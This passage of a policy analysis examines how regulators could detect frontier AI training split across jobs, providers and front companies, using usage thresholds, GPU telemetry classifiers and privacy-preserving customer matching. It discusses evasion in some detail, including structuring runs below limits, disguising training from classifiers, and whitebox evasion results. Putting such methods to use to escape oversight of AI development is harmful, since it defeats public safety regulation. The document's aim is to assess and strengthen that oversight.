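The law sets the reporting threshold. The traffic limit in the second step is the size of a frontier model multiplied by the number of updates in a training run, then reduced by a few orders of magnitude for safety. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. At two bytes per parameter, sending a full set of changes with every update would total about 315 petabytes. A limit a thousand times lower would be about 315 terabytes, which is still a lot of data for two supposedly unrelated jobs to exchange.

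The algorithm adds sequential jobs together even if they exchange no data, because traffic would be a poor guide to which jobs belong to the same training run. A developer who continues training elsewhere has to move the half-trained model only once, and one copy of DeepSeek v3 is little more than a terabyte. The drawback is that the algorithm also adds together unrelated jobs.

The rate test cannot detect a sequence of jobs that each stay below the rate limit. Rates add up only when jobs run in parallel. The combined rate of sequential jobs is the time-weighted average of their separate rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

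The published algorithm could also miss work that is split into jobs run one after another. It takes a list of the customer's "active" jobs, defined as those running now or booked for the future. Finished jobs would drop off this list, so it might never show more than one piece at a time. Seferis and Fist clearly intend the sum to run from the customer's earliest job to its latest, so the remedy is to keep finished jobs on the list. That means storing usage records, or at least a running total, for as long as a developer might take, which they assume is 18 months.

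### The six-piece job under both algorithms

Each of the six pieces in the example is well above the floor and runs at about 11 times the rate limit, on machines with the fast links of a normal training cluster. The first algorithm therefore labels all six "training", even if the customer describes them as something else.

If every provider reports under the same code, the second algorithm adds up the pieces as they run. The total reaches 10^26 at the end of the fifth piece, about 96 days after the start, with one piece left. But the rate test has already flagged the customer during the first piece.

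A developer who wants 10^26 operations within 18 months has to average at least 2.1 × 10^18 operations per second, twice the rate limit. If the pieces run one at a time, at least one of them must exceed the limit, and the rate test would flag it under any code, including a front company's. The scheme therefore depends less on the customer's code to detect sequential splitting than Seferis and Fist's presentation suggests.

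A regulator can flag one piece of a job, however, without finding the whole job. An inspector who visits one front company sees a customer that has used a fifth of the threshold and broken no reporting rule. Without a link to the other five pieces, the inspector has little reason to doubt an innocent explanation. If the pieces run in parallel under unrelated codes, each can run more slowly, and the regulator then needs the link even to notice them.

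### What an honest customer would experience

Nobody has tried the scheme on real provider records. Seferis and Fist defend it with a short argument from their assumptions for each form of evasion. They point out that cloud companies' public datasets of past jobs contain nothing like frontier training, so there was little to test it on. The rate of false alarms is therefore unknown, though the limits give some idea of it.

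A customer reaches the rate limit with about 2,600 H100 chips, which cost about $125,000 a day. A company that runs a popular chatbot on 5,000 rented chips is over the limit without training anything. So is a laboratory that rents 3,000 chips for a one-day experiment, even though the experiment uses only about a thousandth of the reporting threshold. The algorithm refers to a job's "theoretical" operations. If that means the hardware's peak performance, the limit is closer to 1,000 chips.

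Seferis and Fist think the cost of unnecessary inspections would be modest, because only a few companies can afford frontier training. But the limits are set well below the scale of frontier training. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, enough for about 6,000 clusters at the rate limit. The number of customers that size must be much smaller, since a single site can hold 300,000 chips, but it is surely more than a few.

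A regulator could remove many of these false alarms by ignoring any job under 10^24 operations, however fast it runs. A job at the rate limit would then have to last 11 days before anyone reported it. But the regulator would miss a run split into more than a hundred small pieces.

Seferis and Fist also set no date after which old jobs stop counting, so a customer's total keeps growing. If a company trains a new model of 10^25 operations every month, its total reaches 10^26 in the tenth month and the algorithm flags it, though none of its models came near the American threshold. Counting only the last 18 months would help customers who use less compute per month, but this company would still be flagged because it reaches 10^26 in ten months.

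How much this matters depends on what an inspection involves, which Seferis and Fist leave open. If the regulator only asked for an account of the customer's jobs, a company that could show ten separate models might need an afternoon. An inspection that also covered training code would be much more intrusive.

### The customer code

The second algorithm takes a customer identifier and a list of that customer's jobs. Somebody must already have established which jobs belong to the same customer, which is the point in dispute. Seferis and Fist assume this linkage and show that the addition works, which is the easier part.

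Even if providers verify their customers, as the paper assumes, three providers can give the same company three different codes. A common code requires a common source, such as an agency that issues it or an official number from which every provider derives it, and the paper doesn't specify one. Verification also wouldn't link a developer's front companies, because each has a genuine identity of its own.

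The traffic test could partly make up for this. As published, it compares only jobs under the same customer identifier. A regulator could instead look for any two large jobs, under any codes, that exchange a suspicious amount of data. The data flow would then link the jobs, and the customer's papers would matter less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests that providers might detect parallel structuring in roughly this way, by monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses. It adds that detection would be difficult unless providers share information, and that a customer could probably mask the pattern.

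### How much data the scheme collects

Seferis and Fist describe their reports as anonymized, and the reports do leave out names and workload content. But the reports still cover many more customers than threshold-only reporting would, because the reporting floor is so low.

Besides the code, quantity and date, each report in the full scheme also needs the rate, the bandwidth inside the cluster and the volume of data exchanged with other jobs. The last of these is the most sensitive because it shows who communicates with whom. Two companies secretly working on a model together would not want a regulator to learn of it from their network traffic, even if codes replaced their names.

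Pseudonyms may not hide who the largest customers are. Few customers rent 30,000 chips at a time, so an official who follows the industry could often guess which company was behind a given record. Pseudonyms protect medium-sized customers better, and they limit the damage if someone steals the records.

### Pieces that barely communicate

Seferis and Fist concede that if a developer can train the parts of a model in parallel with almost no communication between them, the traffic test finds nothing and the algorithm does not add the parts together. Their example is a mixture of experts, a model made up of many smaller networks, or experts, only a few of which work on any one input. Earlier research suggested that a developer could train the experts separately and combine them at the end, but only on a scale far below the frontier. Detection would be even harder if the parts could be many and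 small. Seferis and Fist recommend that governments follow the research closely, and say that regulators might eventually need hardware that can certify what it has computed.

If a customer has a single code, the regulator can simply add up all of that customer's jobs, parallel or not, whether or not they exchange data. The second algorithm already treats sequential jobs this way. A larger number of honest customers would exceed the limit, but a customer could no longer hide the total by splitting a job into pieces that don't exchange data. The failure is more serious when a customer has several identities, because traffic may then be the only evidence that the pieces belong together.

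Seferis and Fist had reasons to expect that communication would remain visible. The experiments they cite used about 1/500 as much communication as normal training, but for a model like DeepSeek v3 that would still be about 630 terabytes, twice the traffic limit calculated above. They expected exchanges at regular intervals, which would form a recognizable pattern. They also considered any outside traffic from a training job suspicious, because a normal run doesn't need it. The experiments were also small, with models of up to a billion parameters on four servers.

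### Training across distant sites

Some of these reasons had weakened by 2026. The basic method, which Google DeepMind calls DiLoCo, gives each site its own copy of the model and a share of the training data. The copies train separately for many steps before merging their changes, instead of merging after every step. This sharply reduces communication between sites, but it somewhat lowers the model's quality or requires more computing time.

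Large companies have the most obvious reason to train a model across several data centers, since they can't always find enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across more than one data center. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed it had reached in one. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained across four American regions, using connection speeds already available to data centers. In separate tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for the conventional method.

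Reliability is another motive for dividing a training job, because one broken chip can stop an entire conventional run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper behind that work, simulates 2.4 million chips with frequent failures. In the simulation, a single synchronized job spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 percent for a job divided into 16 loosely connected groups. If honest developers divide their training for such reasons, training jobs that exchange data with another site will soon be too common to count as suspicious.

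Networks of independent contributors are also training models over ordinary internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe one such model in *Covenant-72B*. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2, an older Meta model of similar size. Participants shared updates rarely and compressed them heavily, which together cut traffic by more than the thousandfold reduction that Seferis and Fist expected to remain easy to see. To catch such training, a regulator would have to lower the traffic limit, and more innocent transfers would then exceed it.

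By the usual rule of thumb, the Covenant run took about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the reporting floor and about one two-hundredth of the American threshold. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest earlier runs of this kind had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional ones. The computation used by these networks was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI still thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

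That forecast is weaker evidence about structuring than it might seem. Epoch AI was optimistic about bandwidth and mainly doubted that loosely organized networks could gather enough chips. A well-funded developer who rents from large cloud companies doesn't have that problem. But there is no public example of a frontier model being trained across several competing providers, and well-funded companies have so far preferred bigger sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

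### Whether compute thresholds still work

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that decentralized training undermines compute thresholds. Rules that make providers identify their customers usually apply only above some amount of computation, because checking everyone would be a huge burden. But if the threshold is published, he says, anyone who wants to avoid the check knows how small to make each piece of a training run. He wrote this soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that set a threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required such checks.

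Splitting is only part of Ball's case. He also argues that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. Efficient training already puts some capable models below the threshold, and raising it would exempt even more of them. He notes that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. Models that spend more computation on answering a question, like OpenAI's o1, further weaken the connection between training compute and ability. If Ball is right, knowing more about each customer would hardly help a regulator, because the threshold selects the wrong customers.

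He did not expect leading American companies to hide their training. He said nobody yet knew whether developers could divide a run among data centers with different owners, how many sites they could use and how far apart, or whether they could mix different kinds of hardware. Later work has answered some of these questions in his favor, on a small scale. The Covenant participants supplied their own machines, and Google DeepMind mixed two generations of its chips in one run without losing quality. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through chips, calls the prospect that such training keeps scaling up "the strongest sceptical position in the literature".

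Ball's point about splitting applies to a threshold that each facility checks separately. A customer who divides a job among four data centers stays under that kind of threshold, but not under one that counts the customer's total. Seferis and Fist's scheme directly addresses his point wherever the common code works. Kryś and colleagues add that the new methods change where training can happen without reducing the computation it takes, which means that somebody's meter still records the operations.

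Lennart Heim, a co-author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, and the researcher Konstantin Pilz gave another reply in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They consider fears about decentralized training overstated, because only about a dozen companies own data centers capable of frontier training, even when several sites are counted together. They too rely on cloud companies to share information when a job is divided among several of them. They add that a secret network of smaller data centers would be expensive and its construction hard to hide. Rahman (2026) is less reassuring in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which finds that developers could pass existing thresholds with scattered hardware, though at a steeply rising cost. Rahman also finds that chip registries, whistleblower programs and inspections would restore oversight.

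The *Transformer* article itself warns that reinforcement learning could make training easier to spread across machines. In this stage, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Separate machines can produce the attempts with little communication, so developers can spread this work more easily than the earlier stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, more of the work comes close to the case that Seferis and Fist concede.

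None of these replies addresses Ball's point about efficiency, and better customer data would not help with it. Seferis and Fist accept an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and like Egan and Heim, they want the threshold revised regularly. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, barely above the present reporting floor. To keep covering such models, a regulator would have to lower the threshold almost to the present floor and set a new floor about a hundred times lower, where a single job costs around $17,000 at today's prices.

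## Recognizing training without reading code or data

A large number of operations is evidence of a large training job only if the chips were used for training. A popular chatbot can use just as many operations for inference, which means running a finished model, because inference runs on the same kind of chips. A regulator that counts all of a customer's computing will therefore flag every large AI service. If the regulator excludes inference, it relies on providers to identify which jobs are inference.

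Rahman and Tajdari (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the defense against structuring collapses if customers can disguise training as other work. This is too strong for the scheme Seferis and Fist propose. Their rough sort keeps any job above 10^24 operations whatever it looks like, so a disguise would not remove the job from the total. But without reliable classification, the regulator could clear the honest chatbot company only by taking its word or inspecting it.

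### What training looks like from outside

According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a provider can probably judge the type of job from outside, but cannot check details such as the data set used without reading workload content. The simplest test of type is size, since few customers other than AI developers rent tens of thousands of linked chips for months. Billing records are enough for this test, but splitting a job hides its size. For that reason, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the test as unlikely to work against a government.

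Other signs come from the way training works. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the software works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. It then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token and the backward pass about four, which gives the rule of thumb of six for training. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it, and roughly three times the energy.

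Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this difference, because a job that never updates the parameters isn't training. But the factor of three applies to equal amounts of text, and a provider doesn't know how much text a customer has processed. A busy chatbot can use its chips as heavily as a training job does.

The energy per operation also varies, for example with the number format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They calculate that, in the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. With much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the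 inspector could lower the figure to about 6 percent.

Changes in power use over time are more useful for recognizing training than the amount of power used. In a large training job, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, and power drops during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because requests arrive at different times. Memory use, temperature and traffic between chips give further clues. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, large-scale training needs sustained heavy traffic among many chips, while inference needs much less.

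### Testing a classifier

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, ranging from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centers. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the researchers read nine signals that the chips already report: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out.

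Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It first classifies each half-minute of readings as AI work or other work, then classifies the AI work as training or not. The second step relies on the shape and rhythm of the signals rather than their absolute levels, so it depends less on the particular chip or model.

The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time on runs that were not used to build it. It missed about 1 percent of training and misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. A version built with readings from eight of the nine chip models also worked on the ninth, which matters because providers keep buying new chips.

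*Governing Through the Cloud* warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Three percent is not much better, but a provider can combine thousands of half-minute results before it judges a job, which would cancel out random errors. Combining results would not help an honest customer whose normal work always resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari did not test the most obvious example of such work, a service that runs a model for many users at once.

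To test the classifier on disguised jobs, the two researchers spent five rounds inventing disguises and then retraining it to recognize them. They also tested each of their 20 kinds of disguise on a classifier trained on other kinds but not that one. When the training used several GPUs, the classifier still detected at least 99.6 percent of it, partly because communication between the GPUs provided more evidence. Most disguises on a single GPU failed too, although one kind escaped detection about 40 percent of the time.

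Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader knew how the classifier worked. Even that was after the researchers had retrained the classifier on related disguises; the version the evader had studied caught only 6 percent in the worst case. Once retrained on a particular disguise, the classifier caught all training disguised that way, so the advantage goes to whichever side has adapted most recently.

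Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with this knowledge a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. A LessWrong post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, treats it as the normal case. That seems the safer assumption for a classifier that several competing companies would have to run. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping the timing of measurements secret and changing that timing for each audit.

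### How far the results extend

The largest machines in these experiments had eight GPUs, whereas a frontier cluster has tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training jobs to remain distinctive because they require so much communication. This is plausible for conventional training, but less so for newer methods that need distant sites to exchange updates only rarely. The evader who knew how the classifier worked had only one GPU to hide, so the most worrying result comes from a setup too small to train a frontier model. It is unknown how the same evader would do with a large cluster.

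The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and then learns from them. Generating the attempts is inference, so a classifier that examined one chip at a time could correctly label most of the job as inference, and the provider would then leave those operations out of the training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that the two may become harder to separate as they converge. A classifier cannot determine which operations should count toward the total, so a reporting rule would have to specify them.

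The readings also have to be genuine. An ordinary cloud customer controls its own software but not the provider's system underneath, so it cannot easily change what the provider reads. A company that trains in its own data center could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such a company would require a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, a signed channel to the regulator, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. According to the LessWrong post, chipmakers currently have no reason to build these protections. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measuring timing and memory delays instead when a chip's own readings can't be trusted.

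An inspector can measure a chip's electricity supply instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. They also tested it on four ways of disguising training that were not in that data. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of them and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

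These results may not carry over to other recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from the same model of chip. One always misclassified as training a normal stage of inference in which the AI model processes the user's prompt. The other rarely made this error but completely missed one of the disguised jobs. A classifier's high accuracy in the laboratory where it was built is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform at ten different cloud companies.

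Kimpson's own method checks only whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. It learns from recordings of permitted work and needs no examples of training. In a day of tests, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But it flags anything undeclared, including innocent non-AI computing, and someone has to record every permitted kind of work in advance. The method would therefore suit a treaty inspection better than a commercial cloud, where customers constantly change what they run.

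A power meter for a whole building would collect far less data than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that took two readings a second. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected 87 percent of the runs disguised this way when it had a full day of data. In a small real training experiment, this disguise also required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. If the same were true of frontier training, the $167 million job in the six-piece example would cost about $320 million, and the extra operations would add to the total that the regulator sees.

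When a cloud company's customers share a building, however, the building meter cannot show which of them was training. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, might also look like training.

### Whether constant readings are minimal

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it reveals no code, training data or model parameters. But data minimization also concerns how much data a provider collects and what someone could infer from it.

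Taking nine readings per chip per second would produce 2.7 trillion numbers for the six-piece job, while the pseudonymous usage records that reveal the job's total consist of six codes, six quantities and six dates.

Some of those trillions of numbers would interest a competitor. The readings carry information about the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and the way the developer divides the work among chips, because all three affect the rhythm of a training job. They would also show how efficiently the developer uses its hardware and how often the job breaks down. Kimpson and colleagues, in their paper on covert compute, cite earlier attacks that recovered the design of a model from a chip's magnetic emissions, and others that used power and energy readings available to software. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's parameters. Readings taken once a second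 contain much less detail than most such recordings, and none of these studies shows that they would reveal a model's design. But "content-free" describes only what the provider collects, and an expert may still be able to work out more from it. *Governing Through the Cloud* itself notes that some technical metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

However, if a provider classifies jobs using signals it already collects for maintenance and sends the regulator only the result, the regulator learns one more fact about each job. The intrusion then comes mainly from collecting signals more often and keeping them longer than maintenance requires.

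A rule could also limit whom the provider monitors. Customers below the reporting floor of 10^24 operations would need no classification. A customer with 30,000 chips takes about 23 hours to reach that floor, so the provider could wait until then and still observe 95 percent of each piece in the example. Customers who declare that a job is training would not need classification either. The provider would then monitor only large customers who say they are not training. Most of them would presumably be honest companies running AI services, so the burden would fall mainly on companies that aren't training, and the readings would show how demand for their products changes through the day.

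For these customers, sampling might be enough. The classifier needs at most half a minute of readings, and collecting that much per hour would reduce the volume by a factor of 120. The sampling times would have to be unpredictable, as the LessWrong post proposes, or an evader could behave well whenever the provider was measuring. Nobody has tested how much sampling a determined evader could undergo without being detected.

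Once the provider has classified a job, it could delete the raw readings and keep the label, the classifier's confidence, the number of operations and the dates. The regulator needs nothing else to add up the customer's training operations. But a customer accused of hidden training would want the readings to defend itself, and an auditor would need some of them to check that the provider's classifier works. Deletion would also limit detection, because a provider can reclassify an old job only if it still has the readings, and later versions of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught disguises that earlier versions had missed.

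A reasonable compromise would be to delete most readings once the customer has had time to dispute the result, perhaps 90 days, and to keep uncertain cases and a small random sample for longer. The provider would store the readings under the customer's ID code, and the regulator would see them only in an investigation. Monitoring with those limits can fairly count as data minimization, but permanently storing every reading from every chip would not, even though the readings contain none of the customer's software.

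## Matching customers across providers without pooling their records

Once each provider has counted a customer's training operations, someone still has to add the counts together. Each provider can add up the counts from its own regions. Egan and Heim would also make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several, which they think providers probably do already to enforce their terms of service. But no provider can see other providers' records.

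*Governing Through the Cloud* calls for a secure exchange that protects customers' privacy, although a shared database of customer names and usage would be simplest. The paper's reasons are that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them could break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection. How much a private exchange would miss depends on details that neither paper works out.

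### How private set intersection works

Suppose one provider's customers are Aster and Birch, and another's are Birch and Dogwood. The providers want to find out that they share Birch without showing each other their lists. Scrambling the names with a public formula would not hide them. Few companies rent this much hardware, so a provider could scramble every likely name and look for the results in the other's scrambled list.

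Private set intersection prevents this with secret keys. One common version has four steps:

1. Both providers use the same public formula to turn each name into a number. Here Aster becomes 9, Birch 4 and Dogwood 25.
2. Each provider picks a secret key, say 3 for the first and 5 for the second. It raises each of its numbers to the power of its key, divides by an agreed prime number, here 107, and keeps only the remainder.
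3. The providers exchange their remainders, and each applies its own key to the numbers it receives.
4. They compare the results.

| Customer | Starting number | After one key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster, at the first provider | 9 | 87 | 49 |
| Birch, at the first provider | 4 | 64 | 34 |
| Birch, at the second provider | 4 | 61 | 34 |
| Dogwood, at the second provider | 25 | 56 | 29 |

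Birch ends up as 34 on both lists because the keys can be applied in either order. Cubing a number and then raising it to the fifth power gives the same result as doing the reverse. If the providers keep the numbers in order, each can tell that 34 stands for Birch. The first provider also learns that the second has one more customer, but not that it is Dogwood. Real systems use far larger numbers, so nobody can practically work backward to the keys or the names.

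This basic version suits competing cloud companies poorly because each provider learns which of its customers also buy from a rival, which is useful information for its sales department. A dishonest provider could also add companies it doesn't serve to its list to find out whether they are the rival's customers.

### Adding up usage in secret

A match also doesn't reveal quantities. A cryptographic variant attaches an encrypted amount to each entry and reveals the sum across all matched entries. An advertiser can use it to learn how much the people who saw an advertisement spent in a shop. A regulator needs a slightly different variant that calculates a separate total for each customer and reveals it only if it exceeds a limit.

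Each provider can split every usage figure into two random-looking parts and send one part to each of two separate organizations, such as the regulator and an outside auditor. In the six-piece example, the developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers. The table is in units of 10^25 operations, and the two parts of each figure add up to the usage if you keep only the last two digits of the sum.

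| | Usage | Part sent to the regulator | Part sent to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider | 4 | 61 | 43 |
| Second provider | 4 | 17 | 87 |
| Third provider | 4 | 90 | 14 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 12 | 68 | 44 |

Each provider picks the first part at random, so neither organization can learn anything about usage from its own column. The two sums, 68 and 44, add up to 112, whose last two digits give the true total of 12 units, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. To keep smaller totals secret, the two organizations would run a joint calculation that reveals only whether the total has reached the threshold of 10 units, rather than exchange their sums. If it has, the regulator can ask the providers for the customer's name. Everyone else's privacy depends on the two organizations not combining their columns.

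They still need to know which parts belong to the same customer. That requires encrypting each name with all three providers' keys, as was done earlier with two.

The providers also have to do this together. If they compared records only in pairs, each pair would find 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and miss the job. Searching for customers common to every provider would also fail, because a developer who used three of ten providers would not be on every list. The calculation has to include every customer on any list and add up the operations each provider recorded for that customer.

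### A code made from a company number

A simpler method is to give each customer a persistent pseudonym. Each provider verifies the customer's official company number, and an agency converts that number into a code that is the same at every provider. The providers then report large jobs under that code, as Seferis and Fist's procedure requires.

Some existing identification numbers are suitable for matching customers. *Project Aurora* (2023), a study of money laundering by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, describes the legal entity identifier, which has 20 characters and is the only global standard for identifying companies. Egan and Heim include a tax number or its equivalent in their list of what providers should collect. Because the register of legal entity identifiers is public, the agency would have to use a secret key to convert them into codes. Otherwise anyone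 could convert the whole register and look up the name behind each code.

Under this scheme the regulator holds records on every customer above the reporting floor, most of whom never come near the threshold. The secret calculation would show the regulator only the few customers who cross the threshold, so a thief would have much less to steal and officials would have less to guess from. But if the government lowers the threshold, the regulator can check its old coded records against the new figure, whereas the secret calculation would have to be rerun on whatever the providers had kept.

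Coded records also make mistakes easier to find. If a provider accidentally leaves out half its customers, an official who looks at the monthly reports will probably notice. The official could not see the same omission in the secret calculation, because all the inputs look random. The common code seems the better choice for a new scheme, which is bound to have errors.

### Six hard cases

The best test of either method is to compare it with a pooled database of names, because some failures would occur there too.

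| Hard case | Private matching by name | Code from a company number | Pooled database of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name | Misses the match | Finds it | Usually finds it |
| Subsidiary | Misses the match | Misses it, unless the code uses the parent's number | Misses it, unless someone looks up the owner |
| Reseller that hides its buyers | Sees only the reseller | Sees only the reseller | Sees only the reseller |
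| Provider that does not take part | Total is too low | Total is too low | Total is too low |
| Provider abroad | Least data crosses the border | Some data cross the border | Most data cross the border |
| Antitrust limits | Depends on who learns of the matches | Small problem if only the regulator gets the records | Serious problem if providers can read it |

Only the misspelled name is clearly a failure of the privacy design. If one provider has "Birch Labs" and another has "Birch Laboratories", the formula produces unrelated numbers, which hide a resemblance that a clerk with both names would spot at once. Some forms of private matching tolerate small differences, but they also confuse different companies with similar names. Matching company numbers is easier. Even a typing error in a legal entity identifier can usually be detected, because the last two characters are check digits calculated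 from the others.

Providers could also compare several details separately, such as the company number, the bank account and the email domain, and treat a match on any of them as a lead. This would find some of the connections an investigator might notice in full identity records, without anyone having to read those records first.

A provider might also leave a valued customer off its list, and an official who sees only random-looking numbers could not tell. An inspector could catch this by visiting the provider and comparing a sample of its bills with the list. Officials would have to check a pooled database in much the same way, though they would have more information to work with.

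Names are hardly better than codes for linking a subsidiary to its parent. A subsidiary has its own company number and often a name unlike its parent's, so it looks like a separate customer in any list. The register of legal entity identifiers includes ownership, so a provider could make the code from the parent's number if someone has correctly identified the parent.

A reseller causes a similar problem. If it rents from three providers and passes the capacity on to one developer, all three record the reseller as their customer instead of the developer. Egan and Heim suggest that providers investigate who is subletting the hardware, where relevant. Resellers could also file their own reports, but the regulator would then have to subtract the chip-hours in those reports from the reseller's total to avoid counting them twice.

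Nothing can replace the records of a provider that does not take part. If one of the three providers in the six-piece example stays out, the total falls to 8 × 10^25, which puts the developer under the threshold. Privacy may increase participation, because a company is presumably more willing to join a scheme that keeps its customer list secret.

A provider abroad may want to join but face a different privacy law. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that the European Court of Justice overturned two successive agreements on sending personal data from Europe to the United States, and expects similar disputes if American providers have to report on European customers. It suggests that these providers report to the customer's own government, if that country is an ally, and that this government then share some of the information. Each government might then hold only part of the record of a customer's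 total compute use, so governments would have to match their records.

Encrypting personal data may not exempt it from European privacy law. The BIS Innovation Hub stresses that encrypted data may still count as pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because someone with the key can identify the person. But a company's identification number and chip-hours are mostly not personal data, so privacy law should be a smaller obstacle for cloud companies than for banks.

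Egan and Heim find some encouragement in a statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is imperfect because a threat report describes an attacker, while a usage record describes a customer that both companies want to keep. Egan and Heim therefore also mention legislation to protect the sharing. One-way reporting to the regulator avoids most of the difficulty. It is possible with the common code and the secret calculation, but not with the basic form of private set intersection.

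### Project Aurora

Banks have the same gap between institutions, and Project Aurora tested ways to close it. The project team generated artificial payments among people and businesses at banks in several countries, then added money laundering schemes to the data. Some schemes split cash into deposits below the reporting threshold, and none lasted more than 14 days. The team then compared what could be detected from the payments of a single bank, of all banks in one country, and of banks across borders.

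The banks found at most 25 percent of the launderers when each worked alone with fixed rules, as many do now. With machine learning, they found more than twice as many from the same separate records. A model that analyzed the whole network of payments across borders performed best, finding about 80 percent.

The team next protected the data by encrypting personal details and adding random noise to the payment records, and tried four arrangements:

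| Arrangement | Launderers found |
|---|---|
| Each country pools its banks' protected data | About 60% |
| All countries pool their protected data | About 75% |
| Countries pool data nationally and train a shared model without exchanging payments | 70% |
| Every bank keeps its own data and helps to train a shared model | Slightly under 70% |

The BIS Innovation Hub emphasizes that joint monitoring with privacy protection can find three times as many launderers as banks do alone, 75 percent compared with 25 percent. Much of that difference comes from replacing fixed rules with machine learning. Detection fell from 80 percent to 75 percent when the team protected the international pool, which is a better measure of the effect of privacy protection. On this evidence, pooling matters more for detection than whether the pool contains readable names.

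The last arrangement is the most private and found more launderers than the national pools, but it often missed the links between them because each bank could analyze only its own payments. It would therefore fail in compute oversight, which depends on linking a customer's activity across providers. A provider could use a shared model to recognize suspicious customers, but not to learn how many operations its own customer has used elsewhere.

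The experiment differs from cloud computing in several ways, one of which favors the cloud. The team first tried to encrypt all the data so that a central computer could analyze it without decrypting it, but gave up because the encrypted payment data was too large. Cloud companies would have far fewer records to match, probably a few thousand large jobs a month, so heavy encryption would be much more practical. The project didn't test private set intersection.

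Other differences make the results less encouraging. Every artificial bank recorded the same fields in the same way, with nothing missing, so the experiment could not measure the harm done by misspelled names and incomplete records. A payment connects two accounts, and the best model relied on the network of these connections. The usage records of a split training job contain no such connection, because a developer can move a half-trained model from one provider to the next without either provider appearing on the other's bill.

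For these reasons, the 80 percent figure is not a forecast of how many split jobs a regulator would find. Finding them depends more on having the right identifier than on recognizing patterns.

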